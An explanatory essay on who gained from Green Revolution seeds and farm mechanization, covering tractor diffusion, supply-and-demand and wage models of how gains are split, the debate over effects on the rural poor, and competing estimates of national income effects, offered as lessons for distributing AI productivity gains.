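# Lessons from Farm Mechanization and the Green Revolution for Distributing AI Productivity Gains

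## What were the Green Revolution and farm mechanization?

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding crop varieties, along with fertilizer and irrigation, through Asia, Latin America and other developing regions from the 1960s. Farm mechanization was the replacement of human and animal power on farms with machines such as tractors and harvesters. It started earlier, in richer countries, and American farmers began buying tractors in large numbers in the late 1910s. The new seeds mainly raised grain yields per hectare, while the machines mainly reduced the labor each hectare needed. People have argued ever since about who received the gains.

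The name "Green Revolution" comes from William Gaud, who directed the US Agency for International Development. In a 1968 speech, excerpted in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, he contrasted the new farming with the Soviets' Red Revolution and the Shah of Iran's White Revolution. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) trace the early research to a mix of humanitarian concern and Cold War fear of peasant revolts in Asia and Latin America.

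### High-yielding varieties

A high-yielding variety (HYV) is a variety of wheat, rice, maize or another crop bred to give more grain per hectare, usually when the farmer supplies fertilizer and water. Some researchers call it a "modern variety."

The first high-yielding varieties depended on a short stem. Traditional tropical rice is tall and weak-stemmed, and it tends to fall over, or "lodge," when fertilized. The grain then rots in the water or rats eat it. In the early 1960s, scientists at the new International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines tested whether lodging was what held yields down by propping up tall plants with bamboo sticks. Hargrove and Coffman (2006) recount in *Breeding history* that the propped plants yielded about as well as varieties that stood up by themselves and responded well to nitrogen fertilizer, while unpropped plants did worse the more nitrogen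 they got. Short varieties also put a larger share of their energy into grain rather than stalks and leaves.

Short wheat reached Mexico by way of Japan and the United States. In 1946 an American geneticist working for the occupation forces in Japan sent seeds of a dwarf wheat called Norin 10 to Orville Vogel, a breeder at Washington State University. Vogel later passed seeds with the dwarfing gene to Norman Borlaug, who led a wheat program in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) dates that program to 1943 and the arrival of the short-stemmed wheat to 1953. By the mid-1960s Mexico grew all the wheat it needed. Borlaug took seeds to India in 1963. India released two of the Mexican varieties in 1965, and Pakistan did the same at about that time. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Nepal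 and Bangladesh had planted nearly 10 million hectares of high-yielding wheat varieties. By 1977–78 that area had doubled and covered about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land.

Rice was bred separately at IRRI, which the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up in 1960. In late 1962 its breeder Peter Jennings crossed Peta, a tall Indonesian rice, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short Taiwanese one. All the first-generation plants were tall, but the roughly 10,000 plants of the next generation included three tall ones for every short one, the ratio expected when a single gene controls a trait. That made the job much easier, since breeders could keep the short plants and select the best of them over a few more generations to produce IR8. In trials in 1966, IR8 averaged 9.4 tons per hectare, when the average Philippine yield was about 1 ton. This comparison exaggerates IR8's advantage, because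 the trials took place on a well-managed research station rather than ordinary farms. But in the same season's fertilizer trials, the yields of traditional varieties fell as nitrogen rose, while IR8's climbed. In the second half of that year, 2,359 Philippine farmers came to IRRI by bus, by bicycle and on foot to get seed. The rice was chalky, broke in the mill and went hard after cooling, but IRRI released it anyway because Asia was short of food.

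Besides being short, IR8 flowered regardless of day length, so farmers could plant it at any time of year and at many latitudes. Many traditional rices flower only when the days reach a certain length, which ties them to one season. Wu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Both semi-dwarf and photoperiod-insensitive traits in rice were important*, screened thousands of rice genomes and found that most modern varieties of *indica*, the main tropical type, carry disabled versions of both the height gene and a gene that governs flowering time. They conclude that the combination was central to the Green Revolution.

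Lipton and Longhurst (1985) reviewed the trial evidence in *Modern Varieties, International Agricultural Research, and the Poor* and concluded that most high-yielding wheats and rices somewhat outyielded traditional varieties even without nitrogen fertilizer, and that many did so when water was short. Fertilizer widened the gap. They therefore thought the usual account, that the new seeds do worse than the old ones without purchased inputs, was mostly wrong, although farmers first adopted the seeds chiefly on irrigated land. They add that higher yields use more nutrients, so a farmer who never replaces them risks exhausting the soil, and that IR8 needed more inputs and better management than later rices did. The seeds' dependence on inputs matters for distribution because a seed that is profitable only with purchased fertilizer and reliable irrigation suits farmers who already have cash and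 good land.

HYVs spread quickly but unevenly. By 1970, according to Hazell (2003), farmers in developing countries were growing them on roughly 20 percent of their wheat land and 30 percent of their rice land. *Green Revolution* (Pingali 2012) reports that by 1998 HYVs covered 63 percent of all cropland in developing countries, with 82 percent coverage in Asia and 27 percent in Africa. Much of the difference comes from which crops each region grew. Scientists in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so breeders had good material to start from. Nobody had done the same for cassava, millet or sorghum, on which many poor Africans depend, and farmers south of the Sahara saw few gains until the 1990s. Where suitable seed did exist, it was unusually easy to get, because public institutions had developed the HYVs and gave them away, and farmers could save wheat or rice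 seed and share it with neighbors.

### What the machines replaced

A tractor tows and powers the implements that plow, plant, weed and harvest. It replaced draft animals, mainly horses and mules in the United States and bullocks or buffalo in much of Asia. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a US government estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farms 1.7 billion hours of labor a year. About half of those hours had been spent on fieldwork and the other half on caring for horses and mules.

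The combine harvester cuts and threshes grain in a single pass. Previously, one crew cut and stacked the crop and another threshed it. Rice-planting machines, which Japanese farmers widely adopted in the 1970s, set seedlings into flooded fields. People had done this job by hand, bent over, and in many regions most of them were women.

Cotton was mechanized later than grain. As late as 1948, workers still picked over 90 percent of California's crop by hand, according to Tavernetti and Miller's University of California bulletin on cotton machinery. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*, a page on an educational site and so a rough guide at best, reports that machines harvested almost none of the American crop in 1948 but 96 percent by the late 1960s, while the labor needed per acre fell from 125 hours to 25. Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, note that by 1970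 the rural labor force of the American South had largely gone. It is harder to say how much of that departure the machines caused.

### How the tractor spread

Tractors took about half a century to go from a curiosity to something nearly every American farm had. Steam tractors appeared around 1870, but they were heavy, expensive and liable to explode. Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first commercial success. It was small and cheap, and it worked with the plows and grain harvesters farmers already had.

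To explain why tractors spread slowly, Gross focuses on what they could do, whereas economists have usually focused on who could afford one or whose farm was big enough. He separates the *scale* of a technology's spread, the share of potential users who adopt it, from its *scope*, the range of jobs it can perform. The Fordson and its rivals had fixed-width wheels and little clearance, so they could not weed between rows of corn or cotton without crushing the crop. A 1922 study that Gross cites found that such tractors could do 77 percent of the field operations in grain but only 38 percent in row crops. A corn farmer who bought one would still need four to six horses for the remaining work, and five or six horses could work the whole farm, so the tractor was a waste of money.

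The Farmall, which the farm-machinery company International Harvester brought out in 1925, changed this. It sat high off the ground and had adjustable wheels, so it could plow, weed and harvest in both grain and row crops. Company executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, but it survived on money the firm's president had set aside. Ford had no such project. Fixed-wheel models made up 96 percent of the tractors the four main manufacturers built from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose models such as the Farmall made up over 85 percent from 1933 to 1940.

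Gross tested the idea on about a thousand counties in the Midwest. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 points of growth in the share of farms with a tractor, while land in corn made no difference. By that estimate, a county with half its land in wheat gained 20 points more than one with none. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. The result held after controlling for farm size, mortgage debt, distance from dealers and New Deal spending. Perhaps the most convincing evidence comes from the 1940 farm census, which recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor. Farmers in wheat counties tended to own models from before 1930, while those in corn counties tended to own models from after 1935.

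The historian Sally Clarke instead attributes the 1930s surge in tractor buying to New Deal price supports and loans, which gave farmers who were short of cash the money they needed. Gross replies that the Dakotas led the country in adopting tractors in the 1920s despite a collapse in wheat prices and a wave of foreclosures, and that by 1930 around 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car but only about 25 percent had a tractor. He accepts that finance matters for a purchase this large, but it cannot easily explain why corn farmers in particular held back.

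Gross explains the order of events with a simple model of a company choosing what to develop. Features for one use cost less to develop than features for every use, and they sell at once if that use already has implements to go with them. So the company starts with a narrow machine and moves on to a general one when the narrow market is exhausted. Other firms build implements for the new uses only after that. The company also tends to spend too little on generality, because part of the reward goes to those other firms. Gross estimates that if corn counties had adopted tractors as fast as wheat counties, 25.7 percent more Midwestern farms would have had them in 1930, saving labor equal to about a tenth of the region's hired farm work. This estimate doesn't subtract the cost of the extra tractors.

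The share of Midwestern farms with a tractor rose from 44 percent in 1940 to about 71 percent by 1950. Gross thinks wartime labor shortages and a shrinking farm population probably drove much of that increase.

In the South's sharecropping states, by contrast, fewer than 5 percent of farms had a tractor in 1940. The economic historian Warren Whatley, whose work Gross draws on, attributes this to how landowners hired. They needed many hands to pick cotton in the fall and secured them by contracting families for the whole year. With those families already on the land, a machine that saved labor in spring was worth little. Texas and Oklahoma relied on migrant pickers instead, and tractors spread there in the 1930s much as they did elsewhere.

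### Land-saving and labor-saving technology

Land-saving technology, of which high-yielding varieties (HYVs) are the standard example, raises output per hectare, while labor-saving technology, typically tractors, reduces the work needed per hectare. The agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan thought that failing to distinguish the two had left much of the argument over the Green Revolution "badly confused." *Controversy About Agricultural Technology* (Ruttan, 2002) bases the case for separating them on how each affects land, labor and farm size.

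A seed that grows more grain on the same plot usually needs more weeding and harvesting, so it tends to make workers more valuable relative to land. A machine that does the plowing tends to make them less valuable relative to land. Farmers can buy seed and fertilizer in proportion to their land, but they can't buy part of a tractor. Tractors also favor farmers who already have a lot of land because supervising one driver is much easier than supervising many bullock teams. In 36 Asian villages that an IRRI-coordinated project followed, small farmers on average adopted high-yielding varieties even faster than large farmers did, but large farmers were clearly ahead in adopting tractors.

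The division is useful but imperfect. American tractors saved land too, because land that had grown feed for horses could now grow food for people. Large farms also have less of an advantage when small farmers can share or hire tractors, as many Americans did in the 1920s.

### Who stood to gain or lose

Large owners hold more land than their families can work, so they hire labor or rent some of it out. Small owners farm mostly with family labor. Tenants pay rent to farm someone else's land, while sharecroppers pay with a share of the crop, so landowners can gain from rising yields through higher rents or their share of a larger harvest. Landless laborers live mainly by wages, so their income depends largely on how much work is available and what it pays.

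The other two groups, non-adopters and food buyers, are easier to overlook. Non-adopters are farmers who do not use the new technology but sell their crops at prices it has changed. When extra wheat from the Indian Punjab lowered prices, farmers in impoverished Madhya Pradesh, who had no suitable HYVs, got less for the same harvest. Lipton and Longhurst count such farmers among the real losers. Food buyers gain when prices fall, and the poorest gain most relative to their income, since they spend the largest share of it on staples.

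One household can belong to several of these groups at once. A family with a small plot may work for wages in the busy season and buy rice before the next harvest, so cheaper rice helps it in one month and hurts it in another. Lipton and Longhurst therefore objected to the hundreds of studies that examined only whether small farms lagged behind large ones. Because a family with little land may have a good income from elsewhere, they wanted researchers to compare households by income per person. They also pointed out that the poor differ by region. In the mid-1980s, most poor people in Africa were small farmers and most in Latin America were urban consumers, while those in South and Southeast Asia were increasingly laborers.

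Economists now bring up these episodes in debates about AI because they show what happened after a technology changed work in a sector that employed much of the population. The record covers decades and includes land, wages, prices and migration, and nobody has a comparable record for AI yet. The tractor is a closer parallel because it went from doing a few tasks to doing almost all of them, and AI might follow the same path. Gross based his model on economists' work on general-purpose technologies, and many economists now count AI among them. Ruttan made a similar comparison in 2002, when he looked to the Green Revolution for lessons about genetically modified crops.

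## What decides who gets the gains from a new farm technology?

A new seed or machine lowers the cost of growing a ton of grain. Competition may lower the price so that buyers get the saving, or farmers may keep it. Whatever stays on the farm is divided among the people who supply the land, labor and money. The division depends mostly on how easily each group can respond when prices and wages change.

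### Buyers and farmers

Economists measure these responses by elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by one percent. Here e is the elasticity of supply and d is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. Suppose a new technology cuts the cost of every ton by the same amount, a share k of the old price. The whole supply line on a graph then moves straight down, which economists call a parallel shift.

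The price then falls by some share z. Farmers' margin on each ton has improved by k − z, so they grow e × (k − z) more, while buyers take d × z more. The market settles where those two amounts match:

z = k × e / (e + d)

Buyers get about e/(e + d) of the saving and farmers get about d/(e + d), where e and d measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. People eat roughly the same amount of bread whatever it costs, so d is small for staple foods. Extra wheat sells only if the price drops a long way, so most of the gain goes to the people who eat it.

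In a market with sales of $100 million, where k is 20 percent, e is 0.6 and d is 0.4, the price falls by 12 percent. Buyers save $12 million on what they already bought and gain a little on the extra 4.8 percent they now buy, about $12.3 million in all. Farmers keep the other 8 percent, worth about $8.2 million. Mensah and Wohlgenant give the full formulas for these figures in *A Market Impact Analysis of Soybean Technology Adoption*. Farmers' share tends to shrink over time because, given a few years, they can plant more land or switch crops, which raises e. If e reached 2 in this example, the price would fall by almost 17 percent and farmers would keep only a sixth of the gain.

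Trade can reverse the result. A small country that buys and sells grain freely has to take the world price, so its own harvest doesn't change that price. In the example, farmers would then keep the full 20 percent and grow 12 percent more, for a gain of about $21.2 million, and local buyers would gain nothing. Renkow (1994), in *Technology, production environment, and household income*, points out that a common argument for the Green Revolution, that it helped the poor by making food cheaper, holds only where the grain market is at least partly closed to trade. Governments that fix food prices also affect who gains.

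These calculations also assume the same saving on every ton, which nobody can be sure of. Suppose instead that the saving is 20 percent of the price on the costliest ton and shrinks to nothing on the cheapest, which economists call a pivotal shift. The costliest ton sets the price, so the price still falls, by almost 13 percent, but low-cost farmers save little to make up for it. In the example, buyers now gain about $13 million and farmers as a group lose about $2 million.

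The estimated split of the gains depends heavily on whether the supply curve is assumed to make a parallel or a pivotal shift. Alston, Pardey and colleagues, in *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, worked through many combinations using a more realistic supply curve than a straight line. With both elasticities at 0.5, farmers received half the total gain from a parallel shift. With a pivotal shift, they lost one and a half times the total gain, while buyers gained two and a half times the total. The book adds that economists often play down the chance of such losses, though firm evidence either way has been hard to find. This is because the shape of the shift matters along the whole supply curve, but the data cover only the narrow range of prices and quantities observed in markets. When Mensah and Wohlgenant estimated the gains from soybeans bred to survive the herbicide Roundup, switching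 from a parallel to a pivotal shift cut their total from $8.21 million to $4.64 million. Any figure for what farmers as a whole gained from a new seed should therefore come with a wide margin of error.

Grain traders and food processors may also take a share if a few of them dominate the market, because they can then pay farmers less and charge consumers more. If they compete hard, they pass the saving along. Alston, Sexton and Zhang (1999), in *Imperfect competition, functional forms, and the size and distribution of research benefits*, rate market power on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a single firm. Under their formulas, with the elasticities from the example, no processing costs and a rating of 0.2 for power over farmers, the middlemen get about 14 percent of the gain, farmers get 34 percent instead of 40, and consumers get 52 percent instead of 60. The total gain also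 shrinks, because the middlemen buy and sell less than competing firms would.

### Cochrane's treadmill

Averages for "farmers" hide the difference between those who adopt a technology and those who don't. A farmer in the same market might sell $100 of grain and spend $60 growing it, for an income of $40. If he plants the new seed early and cuts his costs by $20, his income rises to $60, because too few others have adopted the seed to move the price. Once enough farmers follow him to lower the price by 12 percent, his grain sells for $88 and his income falls to $48.

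His neighbor never changed her seed. Her grain also sells for $88, but she still spends $60 growing it. Her income falls 30 percent, from $40 to $28, even though she farms as well as before.

In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described this process as a treadmill. Early adopters earn extra profit while the price is still high. As others copy them, output rises and the price drops, and anyone still using the old method has to change or accept a lower income. When the neighbor switches, the seed still raises her income from $28 to $48, but she has missed the years of high profits. If the price fell by the full 20 percent, even the early adopters would be back at $40, and only the next innovation could put them ahead again.

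A family that eats much of its own harvest loses less when the price falls. If the neighbor's household keeps $40 worth of its grain and sells the rest, the lower price costs it $7.20 rather than $12. A family that buys more grain than it sells gains from the lower price whether or not it adopts the seed. Renkow cites studies of Colombia, where high-yielding rice suited only irrigated land. Consumers gained, especially poor ones, and so did the farmers with irrigated land who adopted the seed, while upland farmers who sold rice lost income. Like the farmers of Madhya Pradesh, many of them could not have adopted the new seed.

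### Why landowners collect what is left

Some of the money that stays on the farm pays for seed, fertilizer and labor. Farmers can buy more fertilizer at the going price and hire workers from the next village, so fertilizer sellers and workers usually can't charge much more than before. But farmers can't add to the supply of good land, so the landowner gets whatever remains after the other inputs are paid for at their going rates. Economists call this remainder rent, even when the farmer owns the land.

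Suppose a hectare yields $100 of rice, and its seed and fertilizer cost $20 and its labor $50. That leaves $30 for the land. A new variety raises the harvest to $130 but needs $10 more fertilizer and $8 more labor. The return to land rises 40 percent, to $42, while the payment to labor rises 16 percent, to $58. But if the extra rice lowers the price by 12 percent, the harvest is worth only about $114, and the return to land falls to about $26, below the original $30.

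Tenants on a fixed rent keep the gain until the lease runs out. After that, the landowner can raise the rent, because other would-be tenants will offer more for the land. Who gets the gain therefore depends mostly on who owns the land when its value rises. The economist Keith Griffin saw this in Morocco, where he reviewed an irrigation project for the World Bank, which had financed it. He told Boyce (2011), in the interview *Keith Griffin*, that the project agreement required the government to redistribute land so that the poorest farmers would get most of the benefit. Large farmers learned of the plan in advance and bought out the smallholders at the price of dry land, which left ownership more unequal than before. This is one man's recollection, but economists would expect the same result wherever some buyers know about a coming improvement and the sellers don't.

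### What happens to workers

Wages follow the same logic as prices. Suppose a machine cuts the amount of labor that farmers want at the old wage by 10 percent. The wage starts to fall. As it does, farmers hire back a few workers, and some other workers look for something else to do. The wage stops falling when the two sides match again:

fall in wage = 10% / (elasticity of labor demand + elasticity of labor supply)

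If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 1, the wage and the days worked both fall by 6.7 percent. If the supply elasticity is 4, the wage falls by only 2.2 percent, while days worked fall by 8.9 percent. Total farm pay falls by a similar amount in both cases, about 13 percent and 11 percent. But workers in the second case are usually much better off, because labor supply tends to be elastic where people have other good sources of work or income. They spend most of their lost farm days on something that pays nearly as well.

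However, workers can lose out even when wages hold steady. Where many people are underemployed, the wage may already be about as low as it can go, so when demand for labor falls, workers lose days of work instead. Likewise, when a new seed raises demand for labor, they may get more days of work with little increase in wages. Renkow lists unemployment, population growth and migration from other regions among the possible reasons wages rose so little in many districts that adopted the new seeds quickly.

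Migration can also spread the gains to districts that don't grow the new seed. If wages rise in a district with good irrigation, laborers from poorer districts move there and pull its wages back down. Wages then rise in the districts they left, because fewer workers remain. Moving is costly, though, and the adjustment can take years.

### Did the seeds help or hurt the rural poor?

In the 1970s, critics of the Green Revolution blamed the seeds for rising rents and stagnant or falling wages in some places. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, replied that the critics had left out population growth. The farm workforce in South and Southeast Asia was growing by 1 to 2.5 percent a year, while farmland grew by 1 percent or less, much of it poor land. In the early nineteenth century, the English economist David Ricardo had predicted that without new technology, as more people worked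 the same land, each extra worker would add less to the harvest, wages would fall and rents would rise.

A workforce that grows by 2 percent a year is about 22 percent larger after ten years. With the first pair of elasticities above, that growth alone would lower the wage by about 15 percent. If new seeds raise the demand for labor by 10 percent over the same decade, the wage falls by only about 8 percent. Someone who compared the start and end of the decade would see that the seeds had spread and wages had dropped, and might conclude that the seeds had lowered wages, when they had kept wages from falling further.

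Hayami and Ruttan's best example is the Philippine province of Laguna. Between 1966 and 1975, the share of its rice farmers growing high-yielding varieties rose from zero to 94 percent, and the share using tractors rose from 26 to 90 percent. Tractors cut the work of preparing a hectare from 18.7 days to 9, but the new seeds added more work than the tractors saved. Weeding rose from 13.8 days to 31.3, and total labor rose from 88 to 106 days per hectare.

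The same table shows that yields in Laguna rose by 40 percent, from 2.5 to 3.5 tons, so the labor needed for each ton of rice fell from about 35 days to 30. A seed can create work on every hectare that grows it and still reduce the total number of jobs, if buyers don't want enough extra rice to keep all the land in use. Renkow makes this point about closed markets with inelastic demand. The danger was smaller in much of Asia than it would have been in a rich country with a stable population, because fast population growth was rapidly increasing demand for grain.

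Several studies found that land's share of farm income had grown as the seeds spread. Hayami and Ruttan gave two answers. The first was that population growth could explain the change even if the seeds favored labor. The second was that most of the data came from the first few years, when too few farmers had adopted the seeds to affect prices or wages, and those few made unusually large profits. Hayami and Ruttan expected workers' share to recover once adoption became general. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on a comparison with an Asia that had the same population growth without the seeds, which nobody could observe. They also acknowledged that most of the available studies covered single farms or markets rather than whole economies. They defended only the seeds, and accepted that machines and herbicides could reduce workers' total income.

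Griffin made the opposing case in *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (1974). He called the early breeding strategy "landlord-biased" because it produced seeds for farmers with good irrigation and plenty of cash. He argued that breeders could instead have tried a "peasant-biased" strategy and looked for varieties that resisted drought and disease or needed less nitrogen. He also thought that people went hungry because they couldn't afford food, and that growing more would not solve this fundamentally political problem.

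Money can affect adoption even when no one wishes small farmers harm. Osmani (1993), who was mostly skeptical of the critics, explains how in *Growth and Entitlements*. Small farmers have no insurance and a failed crop could ruin them, so it makes sense for them to let a richer neighbor try the seed first. Profit-seeking banks that can't easily tell which borrowers are reliable will prefer to lend to large landowners. Some critics added that large landowners used their influence to get most of the official credit.

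Osmani reports that up to the mid-1970s researchers nearly always found that large and medium-scale farmers had adopted the new seeds first, but that in later studies the gap had almost disappeared. Hayami and Ruttan thought the gap had been small from the start where the seeds suited the land. In three districts of Pakistan in 1969–70, for example, the new wheat covered 73 percent of the wheat area on the smallest farms and 79 percent on the largest. Osmani says small farmers caught up because they had seen their neighbors' good harvests, irrigation made the new crops less risky than the old ones, and credit became easier to get. Some of that credit came from farmers who took out cheap bank loans and lent the money to their neighbors at a higher rate. Many people condemned this as exploitation, but Osmani defends it as a useful service.

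Farmers who adopt late still lose income, even if everyone adopts in the end. In Cochrane's treadmill model, the first adopters make the big profits, so when small farmers adopt five or six years after large ones, money moves from small farmers to large ones while the crop price is falling. The evidence is mixed on whether large farmers then used that money to buy out small ones.

The two sides were closer than the tone of their argument suggests. Hayami and Ruttan blamed institutions for the cases in which small farmers fell behind, and they approvingly quoted a list of reforms that included research for unirrigated land and credit for small farms. They also described how a technology could come to favor landlords. Owners of large estates find hired workers expensive to supervise and can often borrow cheaply, so they press for research that saves labor, even in countries where labor is plentiful.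 The two sides still disagreed about whether the wheat and rice seeds of the 1960s were an example. Griffin was right that the seeds suited irrigated land best. But Hayami and Ruttan made a strong case that without the seeds, population growth would have pushed wages down and rents up anyway, and they said that hardly any critic wanted to withhold the seeds.

### When machines take over the work

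The 10 percent drop in labor demand in the wage example is what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the displacement effect. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. When tractors take over plowing, farmers need fewer plowmen at any given wage. Two other effects raise labor demand. Machines lower costs, so buyers want more output, which creates more work in the tasks people still do. New tasks for people also appear, such as repairing the tractors.

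The first offset tends to be weak inside farming. Suppose a machine removes 10 percent of the labor from each ton of grain and lowers the price by 4 percent. With a demand elasticity of 0.4, sales rise only 1.6 percent, and farmers still need almost 9 percent less labor. Sales would have to grow by about 11 percent to cancel the loss. That could happen to an exporter with a large world market, but not in a country that only feeds itself. Most of the offset has to come from outside farming, as people spend their food savings on other things and firms hire workers to make them.

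New tasks have also mostly appeared away from the fields, so how much displacement harms farm workers depends heavily on whether they can get the new jobs. This is the same outside option that determined the size of the wage cut earlier. Hayami and Ruttan came to a similar conclusion about the seeds. They thought rising farm productivity was necessary for higher rural incomes, but that wages could grow quickly only if jobs outside farming also grew quickly.

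Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that mediocre machines may be worse for workers than highly productive ones. A machine that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces displaces just as many of them, but it saves too little money to create much work elsewhere. Government policy can make such machines more common. Hayami and Ruttan attribute much of the spread of tractors in South and Southeast Asia to cheap official loans and overvalued exchange rates, which held down the price of imported machinery. These policies meant a landowner could profit from a tractor that saved the country as a whole almost nothing.

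## How large were the gains, and which countries got them?

A seed that raises yields by 40 percent doesn't make a country 40 percent richer, because farming is only part of the economy, and land, workers and prices all shift in response. Checking whether countries that planted more HYVs grew faster doesn't help much, because countries that were already prospering could afford more fertilizer and irrigation to grow them. Economists have tried two ways around this problem and reached nearly opposite conclusions about national income.

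### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Gollin and colleagues started from the dates when high-yielding varieties of each crop became available. International research centers released their first high-yielding wheat in 1965 and their first rice and maize in 1966. Barley and dry beans followed only in 1979, millet in 1982, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984, while breeders did little work on minor crops such as fonio and buckwheat. Every country except Mexico, which had its wheat early, could get a given crop's new seed at about the same time, so no single country's growth could have determined when the seed became available.

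The economists compared the yields of 16 crops that got HYVs with those of nine that didn't, in 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010. They compared crops within the same country and year. A drought or a new road tends to affect all of a country's crops, so its effect largely cancels out of the comparison. Before a crop's first HYV came out, its yields moved in step with other crops' yields. Ten years afterward they were 9 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and after 40 years they were 75 percent higher. The gains built up slowly because farmers adopted the seeds gradually and breeders kept improving them.

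Each country's potential gain was then calculated from the crops it had grown in 1961–64. By these estimates, the new seeds had raised rice yields by about 66 percent and cassava yields by about 19 percent by 2010. A country whose food crops were 80 percent rice and 20 percent cassava by value would gain about 57 percent, and one with those shares reversed about 29 percent. The average gain across countries was 44 percent, with a range of about 14 to 65 percent.

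Gollin and colleagues tested whether countries with larger predicted yield gains became richer after 1965, giving the gains more weight where more people farmed. In a country where half the workers were in farming, a predicted yield gain of 10 percent was associated with about 14 percent higher GDP per person. That is more than bigger harvests alone could explain. They attribute the rest to farmers moving land and labor into the improved crops, workers leaving farming for more productive jobs, and smaller families. Birth rates fell more than death rates, which left a larger share of people of working age. They attribute about a fifth of the income effect to this change in the age mix.

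They estimated the effect of a ten-year delay by assuming that each country's yield gain in 2010 was only what it had actually reached by 2000. GDP per person across the developing world in 2010 would have been $6,306 instead of $7,580, or 17 percent less, and the population would have been 223 million larger. They also modeled a world without the Green Revolution, but they warn that this case is somewhat implausible, since other breeders would probably have made some of the same discoveries later.

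The table gives the losses in GDP per person in 2010 that Gollin and colleagues calculated. "Exposure" combines a country's predicted yield gain with the share of its workers who farmed.

| Countries | Ten-year delay | No Green Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| All developing countries | 17% | 51% |
| Most exposed third | 19% | 58% |
| Least exposed third | 10% | 31% |
| Poorest third in 1964 | 18% | 53% |
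| Richest third in 1964 | 14% | 47% |
| Today's least developed countries | 19% | 55% |

A country's gains depended more on its crops than on its income. Countries that grew rice and wheat gained the most. The crops that many African countries depended on got high-yielding varieties nearly two decades later and gained less from them. For millet, the estimated gain is so small that it could be chance. The least developed countries gained a lot in percentage terms but little in money. A ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have cost them $392 a person, compared with $1,273 for the developing world as a whole.

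All these group figures are based on the assumption that a given amount of exposure had the same effect everywhere, so they can't show whether some countries gained less from the same seeds.

### The case that income didn't rise

Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, started from climate instead. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has modeled the maximum yield of each patch of land, about nine kilometers square, from its temperature, sunlight and moisture, once for traditional crop varieties and once for modern ones. The difference is the potential gain from HYVs, whether or not anyone planted them there. Moscona used this difference, starting in the year each crop's HYV came out, as an instrument for actual farm productivity. An instrument is a variable that should affect the outcome only through the cause under study, so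 he could attribute any change in income it predicted to farming.

He applied this to 115 countries between 1961 and 1990. Where farm productivity rose, a larger share of land went into farming, the share of workers in farming rose slightly, and towns grew more slowly. The estimated effect on GDP per person was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on total GDP was also negative, and a little more certain. He concluded there was no evidence of an average gain in national income.

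Among the 72 countries with trade figures for 1960, productivity growth raised incomes in the quarter that traded least relative to GDP and lowered them in countries that traded more than the median. Moscona explains this with a model that the economist Kiminori Matsuyama published in 1992. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 workers grow all the food it eats. If each of them starts to produce 20 percent more and the country doesn't trade food, 50 farmers are enough and the other ten can work in factories. If the country can sell the extra food abroad at the world price, farming pays better than before and workers move into it.

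The trading country is still better off that year, but it falls behind later if factories become more efficient as they produce more, because its own factories have produced less. So the gain can hold industry back in the small exporting country, which is also where farmers keep all of it. The theory doesn't fit Moscona's numbers perfectly, because the estimated loss per person is larger for countries in the third quarter of the ranking by trade than for the most open quarter.

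### Why the two estimates differ

The studies disagree about the effects on farming as well as on national income. Gollin and colleagues find that the seeds reduced both the land under crops and the share of workers in farming, while Moscona finds that both rose. Their theories are closer than these findings suggest, because Gollin and colleagues' model predicts that an open economy will farm more land when yields rise.

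Moscona criticized a 2018 draft by the same team. That draft based its timing on when farmers adopted HYVs. He objected that adoption might itself depend on growth, which would make the seeds look better than they were, and he pointed out that simple correlations in his own data, which don't correct for this problem, looked much like the draft's results. The 2021 version instead uses release dates, which individual countries did not choose, so this objection no longer holds.

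His objection to using each country's early crop mix still has some merit, because the 2021 version uses it too. Rice-growing countries might have grown faster anyway. Gollin and colleagues answer that countries specialized in wheat, rice and maize had grown no faster than others before 1965, and that predicted yield gains after 1965 are not associated with growth in the 1950s. This is good evidence against a head start, but it can't rule out other changes that affected the same countries after 1965. In South Korea, for example, Moscona notes that manufacturing exports drove growth.

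When Gollin and colleagues leave rice out of their measure, the income effect falls by almost two-thirds and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They reply that this is to be expected after removing the most important crop, and that when rice enters the calculation separately, both rice and the other crops show a clear effect. The estimate also falls by nearly half if they include countries that depend on oil or diamonds. Their case for excluding those countries is stronger, because most of that drop comes from Botswana, which began mining diamonds in 1971, and Equatorial Guinea, which found oil in 1996, and seeds did not determine either country's income.

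Moscona also suspected that large, fairly closed economies had driven worldwide adoption, which would mean the draft had mostly measured countries where he too found gains. The 2021 version no longer relies on adoption figures, which weakens this point, but it doesn't test his main finding about trade. Gollin and colleagues did control for trade and free-market reforms, and their income estimate barely changed. Openness therefore doesn't explain the average gain, but open and closed countries may still have gained different amounts.

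His method also has problems. The potential-yield measure averages over every crop that could grow in a country, including crops that hardly anyone there grew. It predicts actual yields only about well enough to meet the usual minimum for an instrument, and weak instruments give unreliable estimates. His main income results also include rich countries, which the breeding centers never set out to help, and they stop at 1990. The 1990 cutoff is probably the least important difference from Gollin and colleagues, who find a clear income gain even when they stop at 1990.

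Gollin and colleagues published their work in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Moscona (2025) still listed his paper without a journal on his CV in December 2025, and its latest draft appears to be from 2019. Publication doesn't prove a result, but Gollin and colleagues have revised their work in response to criticism, and Moscona has not yet done so publicly.

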